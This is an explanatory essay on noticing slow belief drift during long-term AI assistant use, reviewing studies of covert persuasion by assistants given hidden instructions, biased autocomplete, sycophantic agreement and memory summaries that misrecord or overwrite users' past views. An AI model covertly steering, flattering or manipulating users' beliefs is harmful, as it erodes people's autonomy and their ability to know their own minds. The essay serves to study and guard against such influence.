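# How to notice slow changes in your own beliefs during AI use without relying on the AI's records

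## Slow belief change and what makes a record independent

People who consult an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude over many months may change their views without noticing. Some of that change is ordinary learning, but some may come from an assistant that agrees too readily, or from a way of phrasing questions that the user picked up and never examined. To find out whether a view has changed, a person needs something to compare it with. The most accessible records are the chat history, the assistant's notes about the user and the assistant's answers when asked, but all of them come from the system whose influence is in question. This situation is common. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI daily.

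Suppose the mother of a twelve-year-old decides in January that her son should not have a smartphone before he is fourteen. She thinks it about 85 per cent likely that phones damage most children's sleep. Over the spring and summer she uses an assistant for work emails, recipes and school matters, and phones come up perhaps thirty times, usually in passing. In September she buys him one, and tells a friend that she always thought the evidence was thin. She may well be right about the phones, and may even be right about what she used to think, but her memory is weak evidence of it, since people tend to remember an earlier opinion as closer to their present one than it was (recall bias). A message she sent her sister in January would be better evidence of what she believed then.

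Her "view" has several parts, and any of them can change while the others stay the same. A belief is something she takes to be true, here that phones harm sleep. An attitude is being for or against something, and she may dislike phones as much as ever. Her credence is how likely she thinks a statement is, from 0 to 100 per cent. Confidence is how sure she feels that her judgment is sound. Someone can hold a credence of 50 per cent and feel certain that nobody could honestly go higher. Her standards of evidence are what she requires before she accepts a claim or acts on it. If in January she wanted to see the study, and by September she accepts a fluent paragraph, her standards have changed even if her credence has not. A baseline (a dated record of her judgments from before the influence under study) would not show that change if it recorded only a yes or a no.

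Credence also helps to explain why slow change is hard to feel. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes several competing philosophical accounts of belief. On one of them, a belief is just a credence high enough to act on when the stakes are ordinary. If that threshold is 70 per cent and the mother's credence that phones harm sleep falls two points a month, she could still believe it in August, at 71 per cent, but no longer believe it in September, at 69. The change may feel sudden to her even though her credence fell gradually.

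### Drift and belief offloading

This sort of movement is called drift. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a "gradual, often unnoticed shift" from a starting point to a state the person would probably not have reached alone. Cognitive drift covers beliefs, confidence thresholds, habits of interpretation and the sense of what counts as adequate evidence. Behavioural drift covers what people do, including which tasks they hand over, how often they check an answer and whom else they ask. Here, "drift" alone means a change in beliefs, confidence or standards of evidence over repeated AI use, for better or worse.

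The proposed mechanism is a loop. What people already believe shapes what they ask. They leave part of the thinking to the assistant, which fits its answers to them, and those answers shape the next question. Some alternatives keep coming up while others drop out of sight, and confidence can rise without any new information. The paper presents this as a conjecture about how sustained use works. A year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, which *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarises, fits this pattern because it found that immediate gains in performance could conceal a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. That is evidence about professional skill more than about opinions, but it does show how a visible benefit may accompany a change that people can't see.

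Drift is not harmful in itself. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues say explicitly that repeated interaction can support learning and constructive reflection, and that they worry about drift nobody observes or manages. Earlier in the paper, they describe both kinds of drift as implying a substantial loss of agency, which is not entirely consistent with this. The earlier claim can't be right for a student who has spent a term learning statistics from an assistant and now reads newspaper polls more sceptically, so the milder position is better. But accurate answers can cause drift too, so checking the assistant's facts does not settle whether one's judgment has moved.

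The definition also mentions a state the person "would not typically reach" alone, which is harder to establish. Comparing the mother's answers from January and September isn't enough, because her son also got older and his friends got phones, and either could have changed her view. A dated record can show that her view changed, but showing that the assistant changed it takes a further comparison, such as how much her answers changed on subjects she never discussed with it.

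Belief offloading, the idea that Guingrich and colleagues develop, concerns what a belief rests on. They define it as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief, and they give three conditions. The person must hold the belief partly because of what the AI produced, so that its framing or recommendation made a real causal difference. The person must then reason from the belief or act on it. And the belief must persist, continuing to guide thought and action in other settings. Their everyday case is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and gets the answer Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer shops there for months and comes to be seen, and to see themselves, as the sort of person who does, although their own priorities would have sent them to the cheaper ALDI. (The paper first requires all three conditions and later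 allows that the first two may be enough, so it is best to treat offloading as a matter of degree.)

They contrast this with delegation, in which a person asks the system to collect the arguments and then makes up their own mind. The difference may not be obvious to the person involved, because the dependence condition concerns what caused the belief, and someone can meet it while feeling that they reasoned it all out unaided.

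Drift and offloading don't always occur together. If the mother keeps her January view all year only because the assistant keeps affirming it, she has offloaded the belief without drifting, and comparing her views from different dates won't reveal the offloading. If she instead changes her mind after reading studies that the assistant only located, she has drifted but offloaded very little.

An assistant can influence a user's beliefs in several ways. It can argue, giving reasons that the user finds good. It can agree, and a sycophantic assistant (one prone to flattery) may leave users surer of what they already thought. It can frame the issue, for example by treating a phone as a question of trust between parent and child and hardly mentioning sleep. It can co-write, as when the mother asks for a polished email to the school, sends it, and then feels committed to the position it takes. Or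 the user can let the assistant decide, by asking what to do and doing it. Only the first looks much like persuasion. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a catalogue of effects that emerge over prolonged chatbot use, likewise lists gradual shifts in political and moral views separately from change through persuasive or manipulative language.

### What a person may notice

"Would I notice?" is also more than one question, because a person may notice that a source is biased, that it is trying to persuade them, that their own view has moved, or what moved it. Noticing one of these doesn't guarantee noticing the others. Someone who has read a partisan newspaper for years can describe its slant exactly without knowing how far it has shifted their own views. A customer can see that a salesman is trying to persuade him and wrongly think himself unaffected. The mother might realise that she has changed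 her mind about phones but wrongly credit a conversation at the school gate.

Being on guard against persuasion therefore offers limited protection against an assistant that mostly helps with emails, because there may be no attempt to persuade to detect. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues worry most that users may not realise their thinking has changed, or may not understand why.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, includes criteria for identifying users who came to hold false beliefs through a conversation. Several depend on explicit statements, as when a user writes "I used to think X, but now I believe Y" and gives the assistant's words as the reason. Such statements appear only when a user notices both the change and its cause and mentions them to the assistant, so searching old conversations for them will miss drift that the user didn't notice.

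### How an assistant's record can mislead

None of this requires bad intent. Assistants keep or produce three kinds of record. The transcript is the full text of a conversation. The memory summary is a set of notes the assistant writes about a user and carries from one conversation to the next. The third is the assistant's answer when a user asks, "What did I use to think about this?"

Condensing loses detail that is often essential for tracking opinions. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which examined how language models answer questions about documents, found them turning tentative or attributed statements into definite claims. If the mother typed "I suppose phones probably aren't great for sleep" and the note reads "User believes phones harm sleep", the note has lost her uncertainty. Notes can also lose the fact that something was temporary. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in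 Personalization*, audited 7,051 ChatGPT memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that the system recorded passing health complaints as lasting traits. They were studying health, and an older version of the feature, but an AI's notes could make a passing opinion look permanent in the same way.

An AI's memory also keeps only a selection of what users say. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. Users had asked for only 4 per cent of them (Zaman and Hoque found nearly the same, 4.6 per cent). Even within the conversations that produced memories, only about one user message in eleven led to an entry. About half the entries held something psychological, chiefly desires. Beliefs appeared in 11 per cent of that half, or roughly 6 per cent of all entries. Claude's memory can leave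 out more beliefs by design. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the assistant does not store politics or religious beliefs by default, and switching them on later does not add anything retroactively. This is a sensible privacy rule, but someone wondering whether their politics have shifted may find no record of their earlier views in the notes.

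Outright invention seems to be the smaller problem. Dash and colleagues rated 77 per cent of entries as directly stated in the user's words or fairly paraphrased from them, and about 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. One of the weak entries was "User likes Nirvana", recorded for a user who had asked for bands like Nirvana.

A more basic difficulty is that developers build memory to be current. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's present memory system, describes a background process that revises old entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note that the user went. This suits travel plans, but when an opinion is revised the same way, the earlier view is lost. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants use stored memories, also favors the latest entry when it scores updated preferences, treating the newer preference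 as correct and the older one as outdated. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, some users have a version history for their saved memories, so they may lose less.

Records can also make the opposite error, keeping the old view and losing the change. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used long constructed conversations to test six memory systems that developers can attach to an assistant. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an earlier dislike, but the stored note is "Dislikes parrots". Five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates they should have made, and the best correctly answered 67 per cent of questions about the user. The tests did not include ChatGPT's or Claude's own memory features, so the figures do not directly apply to them.

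When you ask an assistant what you used to believe, it composes a new answer from whatever its search turned up and the wording of your question. Models can also misunderstand the question. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. When X was false and the verb was "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", the models were right 48 per cent of the time on average; with "vaguely remember" it was 33 per cent. Many of them were checking whether X was true. Telling them not to fact-check raised the 48 per cent to 81, so they had the ability to answer correctly. This failure matters for self-monitoring because mistaken beliefs are among those a person is most likely to have since given up. Nguyen and Salim tested open-weight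 models in single exchanges, and the leading commercial assistants may do much better, but they would still be composing their answers after the fact.

### Tests of independence

An independent record is one that the assistant did not write, prompt, select, summarise or store. Independence matters even if assistants are usually right. Any record has errors, and a person can tolerate errors that are unrelated to what they want to measure. But when one system both influences a view and shapes the record of it, the errors may run in the same direction as the influence and hide it. For example, an assistant inclined to agree with its user might well describe her past in a way that suits her present opinion.

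You can judge how independent a particular record is by asking who wrote the question, who prompted the answer, who stores the record, who can alter it, and who interprets it. Wording influences answers, so if the assistant wrote the question, its framing becomes part of the record. An opinion given in reply to something the assistant has just written is partly a response to that text.

| Test | Paper diary | Exported transcript | Memory summary |
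|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the question? | The diarist, or a published questionnaire | The user and the assistant, by turns | Usually nobody; the system picks up remarks in passing |
| Who prompted the answer? | The diarist's own routine | The conversation, often the assistant's last reply | The conversation; the system then chooses what to keep |
| Who stores it? | The diarist | The company, then the user after export | The company |
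| Who can alter it? | The diarist | The user, by deleting chats before export or editing the file after it | The user and the software |
| Who interprets it? | The diarist, or a reader they choose | Whoever reads the file | The assistant, in the act of condensing |
| Grade | Independent | Partly independent | Not independent |

The diary's grade holds only while its owner keeps the assistant out of it. If she asks the assistant what to write about, or has it summarise the year from photographs of the pages, the diary fails one of the tests even though it is on paper. An independent diary can still be inaccurate, because she can flatter herself in it or tear out a page.

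A transcript records what the assistant wrote, which a diary doesn't. The ChatGPT exports that Dash and colleagues worked with contained both sides of each conversation, with the time of each message. This makes a transcript good evidence of what might have changed someone's beliefs, but weaker evidence of what they believed beforehand. The most useful baseline in it is probably the user's first message on a subject, written before any reply, though the user wrote it to get an answer and not to record an opinion. Transcripts may also be missing from the record. Claude's incognito chats, for example, never enter the user's chat history.

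The memory summary is the weakest record on every test. OpenAI calls its version a "high-level view" that may omit details, and Anthropic notes that on its Team and Enterprise plans, individual members' edits to their memories aren't logged, so a reader can't tell what an entry used to contain. The summary is still worth reading as a guide to what the assistant will assume about its user next time. The mother's message to her sister is much better evidence of what she thought in January, and it beats even the diary on one test because her sister has a copy on her own phone.

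## How far AI use shifts judgments, and whether people notice

Whether keeping an independent record is worth the effort depends partly on how much AI use changes people's beliefs. Most experiments on this are brief. Participants state an opinion, talk to a chatbot instructed to change it, and state their opinion again. The study that comes closest to testing ordinary use over months is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

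### Eight weeks of hints

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and most other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After people had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The assistant was to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view throughout. The researchers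 paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks.

The hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On the five-point scale that participants used, these shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 of a point, or roughly 1 and 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also treated one question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot. The overt conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the hints by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

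Much of the gap arose because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had seen the assistant mention it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Still, 40 per cent never encountered the subject. The assistant raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

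Rarity can't fully explain the smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people the argument did reach was 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of that of the overt conversation. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

Seven weekly surveys repeated one of the basic-income questions, and the treated group did not differ detectably from the others in any of them. The effect did not grow from week to week, although it should have if small nudges accumulate. Hints may wear off. The estimated effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the last seven days. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the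 pattern is only suggestive.

Better evidence of fading comes from a pilot that the same team ran during the familiarisation period. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave both sides. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, too small to tell from zero. One answer recovered more slowly than the rest. Eight weeks on, people who had talked to the one-sided assistant were still less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The team had not registered the pilot's analysis in advance, so this detail deserves some caution. Something similar could happen to the mother who changed her mind about smartphones, if her feelings about phones returned to where they were but her impression of what the research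 shows stayed altered.

On a five-point scale, treated users gave slightly higher ratings than users of the ordinary assistant for how much it seemed to be trying to persuade them (0.128 SD, or about an eighth of a point) and how biased it felt (0.120 SD). After the overt conversation, by comparison, the persuasion rating was 1.55 SD higher. Treated users were also a little less willing to go on using the assistant, although they trusted it as much as the others did. These small average differences in ratings could come from a few users who saw clearly what was happening or from many who were faintly suspicious. The ratings also concern only the assistant's behaviour, and the survey had no question about whether users' own views had changed.

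Velez and colleagues say their figure might be too high because few Americans have settled views on basic income, politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and the payments and added features created openings that ordinary use would not. They say it might also be too low because the instruction was deliberately restrained, nobody had trained the model further to make it more persuasive, and participants had used the assistant for only four weeks. Participants had also consented to a study that might expose them to persuasion, which could have put them on guard.

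Three other limits of the study matter more for drift than for the worry about elections that prompted it. The comparison groups also used an assistant, so comparing the groups can't show whether eight weeks of normal AI use changed people's views. The hidden argument always opposed the user's opinion, whereas a sycophantic assistant supports it. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect as soon as it ended and dropped a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 SD effect lasted.

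### Suggestions that arrive while writing

AI influence can be strong even when it is hidden. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write about contested issues, some with an assistant that offered to complete their sentences. In the first experiment, described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, they saw suggested phrases of about 24 words, all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Afterwards, their views were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had written alone. Views also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who never accepted any suggested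 words. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so seeing suggestions while writing seems to have an effect beyond that of reading the arguments.

To get a proper baseline for the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, votes for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw biased suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group's positions did not change. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that Jakesch had found much the same in an earlier study of more than 1,500 people. In that study, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with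 it.

A shift of half a point is about as large as the one Velez and colleagues' overt conversation produced, and about ten times the effect of their hints. The comparison is rough because the topics and samples differ, but it suggests that something other than being hidden made the hints weak. Writing an essay, like having a debate, keeps a person on one subject throughout, while a sentence about basic income at the end of a reply about tax forms passes quickly. By the same reasoning, if the assistant's drafts of the mother's email to the school leaned one way, they could have changed her opinion more than thirty passing mentions of phones.

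Most people who saw the biased suggestions in these experiments called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. This is better evidence of unawareness than the ratings in the basic-income study, because people were asked about influence on themselves. Still, some may have realised that their opinion had changed and thought this was because they had considered the matter carefully. In the second experiment, the researchers could see the change because they had people's earlier answers.

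The experiments don't show that the effect lasts. The researchers measured attitudes shortly after the writing task, and the shift might grow or fade over weeks of repeated use. They also built in the bias deliberately, and an ordinary email program may not have one.

### When warnings help

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither affected the shift, though the researchers had expected that telling people would protect them. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

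Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found the opposite for conversations. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind about housing policy or one of fifteen other political questions. Some first read a short notice explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side. Without the notice, attitudes moved by about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With it, they moved 48 per cent less, give or take 11 or 12 percentage points. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection. The notice did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI, so its effect was more specific than blanket suspicion.

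*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a related experiment that supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT argued against popular misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the influence took different forms. In a conversation, the arguments come from the chatbot, and a person who has just read a warning can discount them one at a time. Autocomplete puts the argument inside the user's own sentence. Williams-Ceci suggests three ways this might change someone's mind. People may adjust their attitude to fit what they have written, they may infer their views from their own essay, or they may later recall the assistant's points most easily. Knowing that the tool is biased does little to prevent any of these.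 This explanation is untested, because the two teams also used different topics, warnings and measures, and neither tested the same warning with both a chatbot and a writing tool.

It is therefore worth warning yourself before you ask an assistant to argue a case, though half the shift remained despite a warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Their participants had read the warning minutes earlier, and one you gave yourself months ago may be much weaker. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently from political attitudes. A warning would do harm if it made people resist accurate corrections.

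### Moral ratings and a weak test of awareness

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects that outlast the conversation. On a nine-point scale, 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating, and four with another that avoided the moral question. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint of 5 and for strictness when it was below.

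Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, harsh ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Mild ratings, which only 26 of them had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings in the control condition hardly changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but neither group's follow-up ratings differed significantly from those given right after the conversation. It is safer to say that the effect had not faded, which contrasts with the social media pilot.

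The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme answers tend to move that way when people answer a second time, even without a chatbot (regression to the mean). The control ratings can't fully rule out this explanation, because they averaged about 5.5 and had little room to move towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that exclude regression as the explanation. With so few participants, the size of the effect is still uncertain.

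They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, since people rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. These ratings are weak evidence, because you can know that a friend is trying to persuade you and like them no less for it. The study didn't ask participants whether either chatbot had been trying to change their mind, or whether they thought their ratings had changed. The convincingness scores were about equal even though only one chatbot had changed anyone's judgments, so that question may not have measured persuasion at all. A sample of 53 can also easily miss a real difference. Velez and colleagues did ask directly whether the assistant was trying to persuade, and they found a difference so small that they needed about two thousand respondents to detect it.

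### Change over repeated sessions

In one laboratory experiment, people's judgments shifted gradually toward an algorithm's bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed volunteers arrays of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad. A first group of volunteers called 53 per cent of them sad, and an algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias, classifying 65 per cent as sad. New volunteers then did the task, seeing the algorithm's answer after each of their own. The share of arrays they called sad rose from 49.9 per cent beforehand to 50.7 per cent in the first block with the algorithm and 61.4 per cent in the last. They answered before seeing the algorithm's answer for each array, so they had learned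 its bias rather than copied its answers. Volunteers who were paired with another person did not become more biased.

The same process can also improve judgment. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence from both. People seem more willing to credit a source that helped them than one that misled them.

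The difference between these results and the flat weekly surveys in the basic-income study makes sense given how much exposure each involved. Glickman and Sharot's volunteers received 300 verdicts on a single question in quick succession, while basic income came up in an average of two or three conversations per user over the field experiment's eight weeks. Small shifts do accumulate when exposure is frequent and consistent, but most subjects in most people's chats probably get far less. A parent who consults an assistant about the same child every evening might get enough.

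Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake and then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer. Their rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent. This rate counts stock phrases in the chats, such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", and does not measure what participants believed, so the rise does not establish that they were becoming more deferential. The researchers had also removed the items the system got wrong, so agreeing with it more often may have been sensible.

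Their accuracy figures are more informative. People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help than before the discussion. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Of the 67 participants, 18 went from doubting the chatbot to crediting it with teaching them. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from dependence and how much from tiredness or boredom.

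Willingness to consult an AI may change faster than political opinion. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on people who talked with an AI daily for 28 days. The share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned personal conversations, and went from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent among those who kept to impersonal subjects. In *Tailored to you*, participants in every condition found the chatbot more competent and more useful from one session to the next. People who come to trust a source more may accept its claims on less evidence.

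### Confidence can move by itself

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to strengthen a view the person had stated on an issue such as housing or immigration, to weaken that view, or to talk about something non-political. The political conversations left people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that the AI could strengthen anyone's attitude.

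*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that language models' sycophantic tendencies increase users' confidence. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also cites their paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Sycophancy may affect people differently from fresh arguments for a political view they already hold, because new arguments can prompt them to think about the view and start to doubt it, while praise for their judgment doesn't. But this is a guess, and the experiments differ in too many ways to settle it.

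Flattery also affects how people see their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds. An AI that affirmed what they had done changed how they judged the dispute and made them less inclined to repair it. This influence is hard to notice because it does not feel like pressure. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic answers more than other answers and often called the models that gave them "objective" or "fair".

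In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, either by reading a statement or by debating a chatbot that had its own position. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user increased both shifts. A user whose opinion stays the same after such a debate might still feel surer of it because the chatbot seemed to be persuaded.

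*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured position and confidence separately, because one can change without the other. Its 304 participants placed a slider between 0 and 100 per cent before and after reading an AI's reply. Crossing the midpoint counted as a switch, and moving along the scale counted as a shift. Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone produced the largest changes overall. Very confident replies also moved people along the scale, but fewer of them crossed the midpoint. A questionnaire that offered only "agree" and "disagree" would have missed much of the effect of these very confident replies.

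### What an instrument has to pick up

The best available estimate is that an AI's passing remarks on a subject that seldom comes up shift people's judgments by about 1 point in 100 on average, far less than one person's answers normally vary. A focused conversation with an AI, or writing a text with one, shifts them by roughly 8 to 12 points. A questionnaire for one person should be designed to detect the larger shifts, and should record the dates of long conversations and jointly written texts beside the answers. Because some effects fade within weeks and others apparently don't, it should repeat its questions soon after each such event and again a month or two later.

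Averages don't show how the change is distributed across people. An average of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1, or that one person in twelve moved by 12 and the rest didn't move. The averages also provide no information about delusional spirals, the rare cases in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together.

Participants in the autocomplete and moving-dots experiments were poor judges of whether the AI had influenced them, so people have to answer the same questions about the subject itself at different dates, on a fine scale, and rate their confidence separately. The mother would record how likely she thinks it is that phones damage most children's sleep, how sure she is of that judgment, and what she believes most researchers would say. She would also need to record what would change her mind, because her standards of evidence could slip while the other three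 answers stayed the same.

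## Why memory cannot supply the starting point

Memory is an unreliable substitute for a written record of an opinion, because many people remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were (recall bias). Psychologists have been testing how well people remember their opinions since at least 1970, usually by recording people's opinions, changing those opinions, and then asking what the first answer was.

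### Recalled opinions follow present ones

In an early experiment, Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write an essay against their own view while feeling that they had chosen to. Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023) write in *From Primary to Presidency*, a study of American voters, that people in such experiments adopt the position they argued for and later wrongly remember having always held it.

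*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a similar result from Goethals and Reckman (1973), who asked high school students about busing children to achieve racial integration. The students then discussed busing in small groups. Everyone in a group held the same opinion except one member, who was secretly working with the experimenters and argued hard for the other side. Most students moved towards that person's position, and their memory of their original view was closer to their new view than to the one they had actually held. According to the psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, some who had favoured busing remembered opposing it, and students typically said the discussion had only confirmed what they already thought. A comparison group that did not join the discussions remembered its earlier answers correctly, so ordinary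 forgetting over the two weeks can't explain the errors.

Wolfe and Williams tested beliefs rather than likes and dislikes, and left a longer gap. At the start of a semester, students rated from 1 to 9 their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only those with firm views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9). In the first experiment, 128 of them came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later and read a text of about 1,900 words on spanking research that argued for only one side. They then rated their belief again. After the experimenter took that sheet away, they circled the number they thought they had chosen at the start of the semester. A second experiment repeated this with 117 students, who read on paper and could take notes.

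The averages below treat believers and disbelievers alike, so that 1 is the firmest view on either side and 5 is "unsure".

| Text the students read | True first answer | Answer after reading | First answer as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against their view, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| For their view, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Against their view, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
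| For their view, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read the opposing text in the first experiment moved by 1.79 points, but they remembered starting only 0.44 points from where they ended. On average, they did not remember three-quarters of the change, and the fraction was almost the same in the second experiment. This somewhat overstates the bias, because the researchers had picked people with extreme answers, and a vague memory of an extreme answer would tend to err towards the middle. Students who read the text supporting their own view also remembered a milder answer than they had given, by 0.42 points in both experiments. Subtracting that from the errors of students who read the opposing text still leaves about 0.9 points.

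Careful reading didn't seem to help. Students who recognised more of the text's sentences, or could list more of its arguments, were no better at remembering what they used to believe. The students knew little about the research and most had no children, so they may have held their first views loosely. A parent who has argued about spanking for years might remember better.

Asking people whether they have changed their mind does not solve the problem, because they have to remember their old view to answer. They can even report a change that did not happen. In several studies that Wolfe and Williams review, people read arguments on both sides of a controversy and reported that their attitudes had become more extreme, but ratings taken before and after tended not to show this.

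### Voters in a real campaign

Laboratory experiments can exaggerate the bias, since they push people to change within an hour or so. Political surveys avoid this by following people whose views change on their own. Markus (1986) found a similar bias in people's memories of their political opinions. More recently, Grady and colleagues surveyed 602 Americans in May 2016, while the parties were still choosing their presidential candidates. They surveyed 414 of them again just before the November election and 329 in January. Each time, people rated Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders from 0 to 100, and in the later surveys they also tried to recall their previous ratings.

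Both the present rating and the actual earlier one helped to predict what people remembered, but the present one was the stronger predictor. When the researchers considered the two together, a difference of one standard deviation in the present rating went with a difference of 0.58 in the remembered one, against 0.37 for the rating from May. For the later pair of surveys, the corresponding figures were 0.59 and 0.38. For example, Democrats who had not backed Clinton in the spring rated her 42 on average in May and 51 by the autumn, when they remembered having given her 47.

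The more confident people were in their memory of a past attitude, the more closely it followed their present one, so confidence was no sign of accuracy. In January, the researchers explained this bias to participants and asked whether it might have affected them. Only 24 per cent said it might have, including those who said they had no idea. One person who replied "I feel the same way now as then" had moved by more than 30 points on Trump or Clinton. Those who accepted that they might be biased showed less bias in the autumn survey but not in the January one, so it is unclear whether knowing about the bias protects against it.

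Voters answered a simpler question much more accurately. In the autumn, about nine in ten Democrats correctly remembered whether they had supported Clinton in the spring. Among Republicans, 87 per cent of Trump's early supporters and 75 per cent of the others correctly remembered whether they had backed him. A choice between named people is easier to remember than the strength of a feeling, and many voters had presumably talked about their choice. The mother could therefore correctly remember refusing to buy a phone in January but be badly wrong about how sure she was then that phones harm sleep.

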